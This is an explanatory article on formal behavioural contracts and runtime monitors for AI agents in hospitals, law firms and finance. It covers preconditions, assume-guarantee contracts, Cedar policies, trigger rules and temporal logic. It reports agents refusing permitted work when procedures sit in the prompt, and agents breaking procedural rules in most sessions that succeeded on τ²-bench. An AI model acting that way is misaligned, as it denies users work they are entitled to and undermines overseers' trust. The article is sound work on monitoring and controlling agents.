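# Formal behavioural contracts for medical, legal and financial AI

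## What a behavioural contract is and how it is checked

A behavioural contract states what an AI system must do, may do and must never do, in a language precise enough for a program to decide whether the system complied. Developers write such contracts mainly for agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that act through other software such as a records system or a payment service. The idea comes from work in the late 1960s on proving programs correct. Engineers of complex systems such as cars and aircraft later gave it the mathematical form used below.

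A hospital assistant might draft notes and file them in patients' records. Its developers have written in its prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every session, that it must confirm the patient's identity before writing to the record. The model will usually comply, but nothing outside the model checks that it has. If it files a note under the wrong J. Martin, nobody will know until someone next opens that file. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes prompts as having no formal semantics and no enforcement mechanism.

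Now suppose the developers also write the rule into a separate program that sits between the assistant and the records system. Each time the assistant tries to write to a record, the program searches the session for a successful identity check on the same patient. It lets the request through if it finds one, and otherwise blocks it and sends the assistant a message about the missing check. The model can still skip the check, but this no longer results in a note in the wrong file.

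A tool call is a request from the assistant to an outside system, together with its arguments, such as "write note" with a patient number and a text. The trace is the ordered record of the assistant's actions and their results in one session. A predicate is a condition that is true or false at a given point of the trace, such as "the identity service has returned a match for patient 4471". The rule about confirming identity is a precondition, which must hold before an action may go ahead. A postcondition must hold once the action has finished. Here, the new note must appear in the record of the patient whose number was in the call. An invariant must hold at every point of the session, for instance that the assistant never has two patients' records open at once. The separate program is a monitor, which reads the trace and reports whether the contract is kept, broken or still open. "Still open"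 means that the assistant has a duty it still has time to carry out, such as telling the ward about a changed prescription.

Writing a rule for a monitor forces decisions that the prompt left to the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), which describes a monitor called ContrAgent, gives a formula for a refund policy: either no refund happens until a policy check has taken place, or no refund happens in the session at all. The second condition makes a session without refunds compliant. If the hospital used the same formula to require an identity check before the assistant writes to a patient, one check would satisfy it for the rest of the session. The assistant could then confirm patient A's identity and write to patient B. To prevent this, the hospital's rule has to tie both calls to the same patient number.

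Xiao and colleagues also measured what a monitor adds. They ran an agent on SOPBench, a set of test tasks that explicit operating procedures either permit or forbid, including a sample of 40 healthcare tasks. With no procedure at all, the agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks and avoided the forbidden action in 48% of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in the prompt, the figures were 52% and 95%, so the agent became safer partly by refusing work it should have done. With the ContrAgent monitor, they were 83% and 100%. Completion was below 90% because in some sessions the agent received the block message and didn't try again, though it could have. With a weaker model, average safety across seven domains fell from 94% to 45% under the prompt but stayed at 98% under the monitor, though completion of permitted tasks under the monitor fell from 90% to 68%. These results come from a preprint,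 and two of its three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source monitor was the starting point for ContrAgent. The benchmark's procedures were also explicit enough to compile, which a hospital's own policies may not be.

A behavioural contract only describes an assistant's permitted behaviour, and the monitor checks the assistant against it. It is not a legal agreement. The assistant owes nobody damages, and the organisation that deploys it stays responsible. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements. A behavioural contract is also different from a "smart contract", which is a blockchain program that carries out a transaction automatically once certain conditions hold.

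### From program proofs to contracts

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (C. A. R. Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

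The equation x = r + y × q is an invariant of this loop, meaning that it holds at every turn. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 each time. Because each turn keeps the equation true, it still holds when the loop ends, and r is then also smaller than y. The proof covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers for which the program stops (it never stops when y = 0), and it doesn't require running the program. Hoare's condition was that the user's intentions can be described rigorously as assertions about the values of variables.

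Bertrand Meyer later turned these assertions into design by contract, an everyday programming discipline that the language Eiffel supports directly. In its tutorial, Eiffel Software compares such a contract to the one between a homeowner and a telephone company. The precondition is what the client must do before asking for a service, and it protects the supplier. The postcondition is what the supplier must then deliver. Class invariants cover a whole class, Eiffel's unit of code, rather than one service. In the hospital, the assistant is the client and the records system is the supplier, so the assistant must confirm the patient before making a request, and the records system may assume it has done so.

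Preconditions and postconditions suit a program that runs from start to finish without interference. They fit less well when many parts run at once and different suppliers build them. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) addresses this situation. It traces recurrent failures across supply chains to incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing failure rates or unmentioned interference through a shared resource. It therefore proposes stating each part's assumptions about its surroundings explicitly, alongside what the part guarantees. It describes the result as a technical counterpart to the legal bindings between the companies.

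### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of traces in which the environment behaves as the contract assumes, and G is the set of traces in which the system does what the contract guarantees. A trace satisfies the contract if it is outside A or inside G. A system satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce does, which is written M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where M is the set of traces the system can produce and ¬A is the set of traces outside A.

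Suppose the hospital's contract assumes that the identity service answers every request, and guarantees that the assistant never writes to a record without a confirmed match.

| Service answered every request | No unconfirmed write | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | kept |
| yes | no | broken |
| no | yes | kept |
| no | no | kept |

In the last row, the contract holds even though the identity service is down and the assistant files unconfirmed notes, because the guarantee covers only sessions in which the service works. Similarly, a supplier whose brake controller needs 12 volts has not broken its contract when the car delivers 24. To put a contract in "canonical form", *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) makes this explicit by replacing the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A, where A is the assumption. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) calls the same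 step saturation, and notes that it changes neither which systems satisfy the contract nor which surroundings it accepts.

The hospital can fix this by dropping the assumption. The assistant can refrain from writing regardless of what the identity service does, so the contract doesn't need to excuse a failure to do so. An assumption belongs in a contract when the system can't do what the contract requires unless the assumption holds. For example, an assistant that has to warn of drug allergies needs the allergy list to load.

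ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, also flags cases in the last row. It checks the assumption and the guarantee separately. A contract gets the value 1 once the assumption has permanently failed, 0 once the guarantee has permanently failed but the assumption has not, and an intermediate value until either happens. In live use, ContrAgent intervenes when either fails and reports which one failed. Assumptions may refer only to things the agent does not decide, such as tool results, user input and permissions, so an agent's choice of tool call cannot by itself count as a failed assumption.

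The assumption-guarantee pair also gives a test for replacing one contract with another. The new contract must assume no more than the old one and guarantee no less, or in symbols A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁ for contracts in saturated form. Every system that satisfies the new contract then satisfies the old one, as *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) sets out. A hospital changing suppliers could use this test to compare the two assistants' contracts before reviewing any sessions. The theory also covers combining contracts, but for agents this work is at an early stage, and Xiao and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards it.

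### Where language models strain the idea

Hoare claimed that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. A language model has no such text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and a company that rents the model often cannot see even those. Alamdari and colleagues therefore treat the model as a black box and reason only about its inputs and outputs.

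The assistant's output is largely free text, but classical monitoring relies on every predicate having a well-defined truth value that the monitor can observe. "Identity confirmed" has one when the identity service returns a match code. Its truth value is much less clear when the assistant asks a patient whether she is Mrs Martin, born in March, and she answers "that's right, love, the fourteenth". A component called the labeller has to determine whether that counts as confirmation. Alamdari and colleagues define the labeller as a function from the history of inputs and outputs to the set of predicates that are true. If the labeller gets a predicate wrong, the monitor can reach a wrong verdict even though it checks the contract correctly.

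A language model can also produce different traces for the same request, because it usually picks each fragment of text by sampling from a range of candidates. Physical systems vary randomly too, but Bhardwaj points out that their engineers have well-understood descriptions of the variation, such as the bell curve for sensor noise, and that no comparable description exists for sampled text. He therefore states contracts as probabilities of compliance, which a later section covers.

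The agent's surroundings are also hard to specify. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, researchers can compute a "shield" that filters out unsafe actions if they have a formal model of the environment. Bhardwaj calls such a model infeasible for agents that work in open-ended natural language. This seems right, because nobody can list everything that a patient might type or a referral letter might contain. In practice, A covers only a few conditions that a program can check, and the monitor will not detect problems in the environment that A leaves out.

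### Proofs about models, proofs about rules, and monitoring

The term "formal assurance" covers three activities. The most ambitious is a proof about the model, which would show that every trace the agent could produce satisfies the contract. Hoare gave such a proof for a division program. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Alamdari and colleagues attempt one for a language model, which is typical of current work.

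Proof about the rule set checks whether the rules are compatible, without involving the model. ContrAgent looks for a trace that satisfies all the assumptions and guarantees in its library at once. If none exists, it searches for the smallest groups of rules that conflict, such as a limit of five calls to a tool and a requirement for more than seven. Cedar, a language for access rules, supports similar analysis. ContrAgent's test can miss conflicts that arise only in some situations. Suppose one hospital rule requires a note immediately after any emergency treatment, and another forbids notes before the patient's identity is certain. The rules conflict when an unconscious patient whom nobody can identify receives emergency treatment. But a session without emergencies satisfies both rules, so the search finds a trace and reports no conflict.

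Monitoring checks one run at a time. A monitor that only observes seems the weakest of the three methods, because a thousand clean sessions prove nothing about the next. A monitor that can block calls can enforce rules of the form "never this before that" in every session, whatever the model does. The assistant and monitor together then satisfy a rule that nobody could prove the assistant alone would follow. This works only if the predicates are accurate and every route to the record passes through the monitor. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully and cannot address harm done in free text.

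Effective checking also depends on having the right rules. In the same study's replay of 5,435 recorded SOPBench traces that the benchmark counts as unsafe, the contract library caught 75.1%. Perfect knowledge of the most influential predicate, whether the final action had succeeded, raised that to only 75.4%. The study attributes the remaining quarter to gaps in what the contracts covered.

### When the check takes place

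Developers can check the same contract before release, before each action, or afterwards on stored logs. Before release, they run the agent through simulated sessions and examine the traces. This can keep a bad agent from reaching patients, but only if its faults show up in the sessions the developers thought to simulate.

Of the three checks, only the one before each action can stop a particular wrong entry in a record. It works less well for duties than for prohibitions. If the assistant must tell the ward about every changed prescription and has not yet sent a message, there is no forbidden call to block. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unmet duties when the session is about to end and records a failure if the agent still does nothing. A monitor also cannot reverse a tool call that has already run. It can withhold a bad result from the agent, but the effects in the outside system remain.

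Checking logs is too late to prevent a violation in the session they record, but it suits rules that apply over long periods. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay a valid invoice, which it can satisfy by paying the next day or months later. Logs also show violations in sessions that ended with the right outcome. Xiao and colleagues replayed customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent by the final state of a database. By that score, Claude 3.7, now an old model, succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. It did not complete any task all four times without breaking a rule. Most of this was due to one rule, which forbids sending the customer text and making a tool call in the same turn. The model broke that rule in 97% to 99% of its successful sessions. If the rule is excluded,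 the share of tasks it completed all four times without a violation rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

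## Deciding which requirements a contract can hold

A policy document usually mixes rules that a program can check with rules that only a person can apply. A hospital's prescribing policy might require a unit on every dose and also require staff to stop any drug whose risks outweigh its benefits. Before formalising the requirements, developers have to sort them by what it takes to decide whether the assistant complied.

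### Sorting the sentences

Many sentences in a policy document require nothing of the agent and can be removed first. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) keeps as requirements only 51 of the 120 sentences in the policy from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. It excludes plain information, such as a note that a user's profile contains an email address. It also excludes demands that an agent can't meet through its own behaviour, such as a ban on permanently storing personal data.

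The remaining sentences often contain several rules. The checker for in-car assistants in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) splits these sentences until each rule has one condition and one remedy. "Check the allergy list and explain any risk clearly to the patient" becomes two rules. A program can search the trace for the allergy check, but somebody has to read the explanation to decide whether it was clear.

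The developers can then ask these questions about each rule, in order, and stop at the first yes:

1. Can a program decide it from the fields of the proposed tool call, if necessary by comparing them with a stored record? Then it is a field rule.
2. Can a program decide it from which events happened and in what order? Then it is an order rule.
3. Would competent readers agree on the answer from the text of the messages or documents alone? Then it is a text rule, and a labeller has to supply the answer.

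If the answer to all three questions is no, the rule is a referral rule. It calls for professional judgement, so the contract can only require the agent to pass the decision to a person. A rule with several predicates belongs in the same group as its hardest predicate.

The line between text rules and referral rules is the least obvious, but checking whether experts agree is a practical way to find it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends that at least two experts label a sample of cases independently, and treats persistent disagreement as a likely sign of an ambiguous rule. If two experienced staff members agree after reading only the message, the rule is a text rule. If they ask for the patient's history or start arguing about good practice, it probably needs referral.

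The nine requirements below are illustrations.

| Field | Requirement | Group | Predicate the contract needs | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Every drug order states a dose and a unit | Field | The dose and unit fields have valid values | The monitor, from the call |
| Medicine | Read the allergy list before ordering a drug | Order | An earlier read of this patient's list succeeded | The monitor, from the trace |
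| Medicine | Stop a drug when its risks outweigh its benefits | Referral | A prescriber has approved stopping this drug for this patient | The prescriber; the monitor looks for the approval |
| Law | Clear conflicts of interest before opening a case | Order | An earlier search on the same parties found no conflict | The monitor, from the trace |
| Law | Never predict the outcome of a case to a client | Text | The outgoing message contains no prediction | A labeller, from the message |
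| Law | Never send the other side privileged documents (confidential lawyer-client material) | Referral | A lawyer has reviewed and released this document | The lawyer; the monitor looks for the release |
| Finance | Make no single payment above £10,000 | Field | The amount is at most 10,000 and the currency is pounds | The monitor, from the call |
| Finance | Refund a fee as goodwill only if the customer explicitly asks | Text, though it looks like an order rule | The customer has asked for a refund | A labeller, from the conversation |
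| Finance | Recommend only investments that suit the client | Referral | A qualified adviser has approved this recommendation for this client | The adviser; the monitor looks for the approval |

The dose and allergy rules have counterparts in an 88-rule policy that Hong and colleagues had language models draft for a medical records assistant. Mondl, Maisel and Brock later translated that policy into Cedar, a language for writing access rules, in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026).

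Referral rules are easy to monitor. To enforce the rule about privileged documents, the monitor only needs to check for a lawyer's release earlier in the trace, though it can't detect whether the lawyer read the document.

A rule can also belong to an easy group and still be impossible to code as written. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly sorted 1,361 instructions for coding agents from 64 software projects. Of these, 29% concerned a single action, 16% the relation between several actions, 38% the contents of files, and 17% only the agent's reasoning or style. A program could in principle observe whether the agent complied with the 1,127 instructions outside that last group, but only 26% of those named everything the check would need. The rest relied on the task at hand or on phrases such as "the full test suite", which somebody had to match to a particular command.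 Rules about the relation between several actions were incomplete most often, at 95%. Clinical policies may give different percentages, but they have the same problem. "The allergy list" could mean the coded list in the record or a paragraph in a referral letter, and the developers have to find out which.

### A rule that looks checkable

The goodwill refund rule names one tool call and one condition, with no vague adjective like "suitable", but checking it still requires interpreting whether the customer asked for a refund. τ²-bench has a similar rule, which forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues class that rule as unenforceable by program code because something has to interpret what counts as an explicit request. For example, a search for the word "refund" would accept "I'm not after a refund, I just want to know what this charge is"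 and miss "can you take this off my bill?"

They suggest a weaker but more precise replacement, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly "compensation". A program can check this. But customers who ask in ordinary English can't get compensation until they learn the word, and an agent that tells them the word has more or less offered it. A bank could instead add a "request a refund" button to its app. The trace would then record the request as an event, so the requirement could be written as an order rule.

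Either repair changes the policy, so the developers should record it as a change. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses 45 rules for 43 tools to cover the part of three τ²-bench policies that can be enforced by checking tool calls. Two of the rules are stricter than the written policy, and the evaluation separately counts the calls they block. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a blocked call broke the organisation's policy or only the programmer's version of it.

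### How many policies are concrete enough

All of this assumes that someone has written the rules down. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents, from papers published between January 2022 and March 2026. In 49 of them (61%), the agent receives no security or safety policy. Another 19 (24%) give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Seven (9%) have rules concrete enough to verify, though two of these have them only for individual tasks. The remaining five gave too little information to classify.

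The five benchmarks with general, verifiable rules all test agents with a fixed job, such as handling airline bookings. That makes sense because such agents have few tools and their developers can list what might go wrong. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for such agents lack general rules.

When a benchmark has no policy, its rules can't always be inferred from which behaviours it scores as wrong. Hong and colleagues considered this approach and gave up on it. In a customer relations benchmark, one task expects the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, while another expects an answer to a nearly identical question. No single rule fits both tasks. A hospital that tries to infer its policy from past decisions could run into the same problem.

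They then asked how many stated requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They used τ²-bench, CAR-bench (a benchmark for in-car voice assistants) and their own synthetic policy for MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical records assistants.

| Benchmark | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
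| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple mechanisms: a check on a call's arguments, a fixed output format, a confirmation step outside the model, or a fixed reply template. The other five, all medical, needed a check on the order of events or on where information flows.

Hong and colleagues call their 74% a conservative lower bound because other people might find ways to enforce more of the requirements, but the bound doesn't apply to a hospital's or law firm's own documents. The two benchmarks with existing policies qualified for the study because their rules were already concrete, and language models wrote the medical policy when prompted for verifiable rules. The enforceable share could be much lower for an ordinary professional code full of words like "appropriate".

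The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, common sense, and set procedures in conversation. The order of steps is usually easy to check, but not when the steps leave no tool call in the trace. For example, if the agent must ask for a customer's details before the trip details, somebody has to read the text to find the two questions.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, seem to disagree with Hong and colleagues about how many of τ²-bench's requirements a contract can enforce. They classify about two thirds of its airline requirements as procedural, such as obtaining consent or summarising a booking, and conclude that a check that reads only a call's arguments cannot enforce most requirements. When they hid the conversation from their checker, a language model, it allowed no booking changes in 104 runs that needed one. Part of the disagreement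 probably comes from counting, since Hong and colleagues count sentences, while Kang and colleagues count items in a separate checklist for each tool, where one sentence about consent can appear several times. Another part comes from what developers may change. Hong and colleagues count consent as enforceable because a program can ask for it outside the model, whereas Kang and colleagues leave the chat as it is, so their checker has to find the consent there. A developer who can redesign the application can therefore put more rules into a contract than one who can only add a monitor.

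### Stating acceptable outcomes

Tests for ordinary software often compare the result with one correct answer. This works badly for agents because several results may be equally good, and sometimes the right response is not to act. For example, a hospital assistant should not order a drug if the patient's allergy list fails to load, but a contract that accepts only a completed order would count not ordering the drug as a failure.

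Song proposes a contract with five parts, written (C, I, A, V, G). For an assistant that prepares drug orders, they could look like this:

- C is the context: what the user has authority to do and which evidence the task requires. Here, a prescriber has logged in, and the assistant needs the allergy list.
- I is the input, such as a request to order amoxicillin for J. Martin.
- A is the class of acceptable outcomes, any one of which satisfies the contract.
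- V is the verdict, a procedure that grades the trace as pass, fail or indeterminate. It combines coded checks with a model that grades wording against written criteria.
- G sets limits on time, cost and tool calls, along with absolute prohibitions.

For this request, A might have four members. The assistant can prepare the order if the allergy list loaded and shows no conflict. It can abstain if the list is missing or out of date, and say which evidence it lacks. It can escalate to a pharmacist if the list shows a possible reaction. It can ask the prescriber to clarify if two patients are called J. Martin. Song keeps abstention, escalation and clarification separate because they point to different problems: poor evidence, high risk and an unclear request.

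Each outcome needs its condition, because otherwise an assistant that escalated everything would satisfy the contract and be useless. Song therefore also counts and limits "avoidable abstentions", where the agent refused or escalated although it had the evidence and authority to act. The SOPBench results showed that this kind of overblocking is a real risk.

The contract also has to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. Song gives each required item a status: resolved with a value, an empty match (the search worked but found nothing), a lookup error, or stale. The system must never treat a lookup error as "no allergies". An empty match is harder to interpret, because if the hospital explicitly records "no known allergies", an empty list may only mean that nobody has asked the patient. The contract therefore has to state how to treat an empty match.

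Song tested this distinction on a small program that shares out electrical power between data centres. The task was to find 600 kW across two sites, one with 400 kW available and the other with no record. A common coding shortcut treated the missing record as zero, so the program reported a 200 kW shortage. The version with the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the site with no record. The test involved no language model and shows only that the rule can be coded. Song also says the paper includes no controlled experiment on a named model.

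### Hard and soft rules

An agent may never break a hard rule, but a soft rule allows some failures. Song suggests that a hard rule should hold in all three to five trials of every test case, while a quality rule might need to hold in 95% of cases. If the grader can't reach a verdict, Song counts this as a failure for a safety or abstention rule but leaves it out of the tally for a quality rule.

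An average over both kinds of requirement can hide a serious breach. Song gives an example with invented numbers, in which an agent decides whether to publish product reviews. After a change to its prompt, the agent needlessly escalates only 3 of 20 reviews instead of 10, and its overall pass rate rises from 91% to 93.5%. But it approves 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data, which it never did before. The new prompt therefore fails a hard rule on personal data despite its higher average.

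The two kinds of rule also need different responses while the agent is running. In *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, an action that breaches a hard constraint is blocked, while a breach of a soft one is logged or slows the agent down. A separate class, escalation constraints, sends the case to a human operator. *SARC* treats a constraint as hard only if a program can decide it before or during the action.

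Serious rules about text are difficult to enforce because a labeller will sometimes miss a violation. A law firm, for example, may consider a forbidden prediction to a client as bad as an unauthorised payment. The firm can accept some misses, or it can turn the rule into a referral rule that requires a lawyer to approve every message about a case's prospects. A labeller must still identify those messages unless the lawyer approves every message the system sends. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, permits narrow yes/no questions to a language model, whose answers can only restrict what the coded rules already allow. If the model makes a mistake, the coded rules still ensure that the message goes only to the client, but the client may still receive the prediction.

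Defining a vague term can sometimes make a serious rule enforceable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where "sensitive" depends on context and formal policy languages can't express it. A hospital can replace "sensitive" with a list of record types and strictly enforce the resulting rule. The rule then covers only those types, and somebody has to take responsibility for what the list leaves out.

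### Who should sign off

Under Song's scheme, the business owner approves the intended behaviour with help from domain experts, and an engineering lead helps write the evidence requirements. A contract's author cannot mark it as approved. Dividing the approval further by group makes sense because each group goes wrong in a different way.

Field rules usually fail on values and units. The head of payments should approve the £10,000 limit, and an engineer should confirm that the payment service uses pounds, not pence. In medicine, even simple values need an expert. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable rules out of their clinical experiment because they lacked medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes templates with adjustable parameters for common kinds of rule, so that such experts don't have to write code.

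The danger with order rules is that someone forgets an exception. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation of the form "when, then, unless", which it reports is accessible to lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. One of its example rules stops a triage robot from examining patients of a certain religion, unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. The person who runs the ward should approve such a rule in a notation they can read, because they would think of the emergency and a programmer might not.

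Text rules need approval from whoever is responsible for the agent's messages, such as a supervising lawyer. That person should review labelled examples as well as the rules' wording, since the labeller's decisions determine which messages go out.

The professionals who will receive referred cases should set the referral rules, since they need to agree on which decisions come to them and have time to make them. A lawyer should also approve any reading of the law that the contract relies on. Jureta, Siena and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering*, distinguish a legal text from a model of its norms, which is always somebody's interpretation. They use the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. If a hospital lets nurses carry patient files between doctors, someone may object that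 the nurses don't know the privacy rules, and the hospital can answer that it will train them. Jureta and colleagues treat compliance as a claim that has to survive such objections, so whoever signs off on a reading of the law should be able to defend it.

Whoever is accountable for the harm if an agent breaks a rule should decide whether that rule is hard or soft. The development team has a release date to meet, so it has a reason to soften a rule that its agent keeps failing. Song forbids automated tools that improve an agent from changing the criteria that score it, and the same restriction is sensible for the team.

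## Choosing a language for rules about actions and their order

Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a financial application's rule that bans any transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. The rule combines a field rule about the amount with an order rule about the authorisation, but versions of it written in different languages allow different payments.

A three-step trace shows the differences. A manager approves a payment, the agent pays $12,000, and then the agent pays $15,000. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether one approval can cover both payments. A finance department would almost certainly want a second approval, so the contract should reject the second payment.

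### Permission rules

A permission rule decides whether a particular request may go ahead. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe the permission language that Amazon Web Services developed and uses in its own products. Every request to Cedar has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which holds other facts such as the time. The payment rule could look like this:

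```
permit(principal == Agent::"payments",
       action == Action::"Pay", resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 10000 && !context.approved };
```

The first policy permits the agent to make payments, and the second forbids large ones without approval. Cedar denies any request that no permit policy matches, so this agent can pay but can't, for example, open an account. A matching forbid policy overrides any matching permit policy, so a colleague who later adds a permit policy for urgent suppliers can't accidentally allow large payments without approval. The same rule makes exceptions awkward. To exempt large payroll payments from approval, the developer has to write the exception into the forbid policy's condition, because a separate permit policy would have no effect.

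Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the surrounding software has to supply the value of `approved`. Mondl and colleagues call Cedar "stateless by design" and say that this limits it when the order of actions matters. Some of their medical rules do depend on sequence, such as requiring an allergy check before a medication order, but the surrounding software has to supply the history. For payments, that software would set `approved` to true when the manager approves. The $15,000 payment then goes through unless the software sets the value back to false after the first payment, so ordinary code outside Cedar has to handle the hardest part of the rule.

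A missing value causes a worse problem. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if a policy produces an error, Cedar ignores it and decides from the remaining policies. If the software forgets to send `approved`, the forbid policy produces an error for a $12,000 payment and the permit policy lets the payment through. A safer condition first tests whether the value exists:

```
when { context.amount > 10000 &&
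       !(context has approved && context.approved) };
```

A missing value now counts as no approval. If the developers declare `approved` as optional, Cedar's validator requires every policy to check that the value exists before using it, so the validator can catch the original mistake before deployment.

Cedar's limits make unusually strong analysis possible. Its compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or establishes that none exist. Developers can check whether any payment above $10,000 could succeed with `approved` set to false, given all the policies in force. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer rewrites the policies of a to-do-list application, and the solver finds that an intern can no longer see his own lists. Such checks took an average of 75.1 milliseconds for their example applications.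 But the solver takes the value of `approved` as given, so it can't establish that a manager approved the payment.

### Policies that depend on the path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* defines a policy as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that returns the probability that an agent's proposed step violates the policy. A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has completed, s* is the proposed step, and Σ is information shared between all the organisation's agents. The paper treats permission rules as a special case. Ordinary access control uses only the agent and the type of step. Cedar can also use the details of the step, but it has no access to P unless someone supplies it.

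The shared information Σ matters if one agent obtains the approval and another makes the payment. A monitor that reads only the second agent's trace would find no approval and block a legitimate payment. A monitor could also use Σ to stop two agents from using the same approval.

The framework is conceptual and has no experiments, and at least two of its three authors work for a company, Kyvvu. It leaves the choice of policy language open. Its approval rule blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless the path contains an approval step. Any earlier approval satisfies this rule, so it would allow the $15,000 payment. The framework also combines policy scores as if they were independent, so two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.75 even if both reflect the same uncertainty.

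### Trigger rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe rules that obtain an authorisation instead of looking for one. Each rule names an event that activates it, a condition to check and an enforcement action. Their example has the user confirm a bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The payment rule can follow the same pattern:

```
rule @large_payment
trigger Pay
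check
  amount_above(10000)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

Just before each payment, AgentSpec evaluates `amount_above(10000)`, a predicate that a developer must write. If the predicate is true, AgentSpec pauses the agent until the user confirms the payment. Other enforcement actions stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model examine the situation. Using a language model would not satisfy the payment rule, because no human takes part.

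On the example trace, the manager's approval in the first step has no effect. AgentSpec requests confirmation for the $12,000 payment and again for the $15,000 one, so it handles the second payment correctly even though the rule contains nothing about order. Each payment's amount and payee are also already fixed when confirmation is requested. One practical drawback is that the agent's user has to be available whenever the agent makes a large payment. Another is that this user may be the employee who wanted the payment.

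This approach doesn't help when the evidence has to exist beforehand, such as a conflict search by another department of a law firm. AgentSpec has no operators for order, so a developer would have to write a predicate that searches the history. That code can contain the same mistake as the code that sets Cedar's `approved` value.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on coding agents, household robots and self-driving cars. It stopped over 90% of the unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. The bank transfer was an illustration, not part of the tests.

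### Temporal logic over finite traces

Temporal logic has operators for order, so we can specify in the rule itself when an approval counts. Each formula is true or false at a given step of the trace. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any conditions.

| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds at this step and at every later one |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at this step or a later one |
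| X φ | next | there is a next step and φ holds there |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step from this one until then |
| Y φ | previous | there is a previous step and φ held there |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ held at this step or an earlier one, and φ has held at every step after that, up to and including this one |

Alamdari and colleagues evaluate their formulas over endless traces. On an endless trace, the rule "eventually pay the invoice" can never be judged broken, because the payment might still come later. ContrAgent uses finite traces, so the rule is broken if the session ends without payment.

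Let `pay` mean a payment above $10,000 and `approve` the manager's approval. A natural first attempt is "no payment until approval", which also has to allow for sessions without large payments:

(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". This formula has the same form as the refund rule in ContrAgent, where one policy check covers the whole session. On the example trace, the approval in the first step permanently satisfies the formula, so the formula allows both payments.

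The corrected formula limits each approval to one payment:

G(pay → Y(¬pay S approve))

In words, every large payment must come after an approval, with no other large payment in between. At the second step of the trace, the monitor checks the first step, finds the approval, and accepts the $12,000 payment. At the third step, it checks the second step, where "no payment since approval" is false because of the $12,000 payment, so it rejects the $15,000 payment. Without the operator Y, the monitor would evaluate "no payment since approval" at the step of the payment itself, where it is always false, and would reject every large payment.

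A compiler can turn any formula of this kind into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the trace. For the corrected formula, it needs three states:

| Current state | After an approval | After a large payment | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval available | Approval available | Broken | No change |
| Approval available | No change | No approval available | No change |
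| Broken | No change | No change | No change |

The automaton for "no payment until approval" differs in only one cell. In the state "Approval available", a large payment leaves the state unchanged, so one approval permits any number of large payments.

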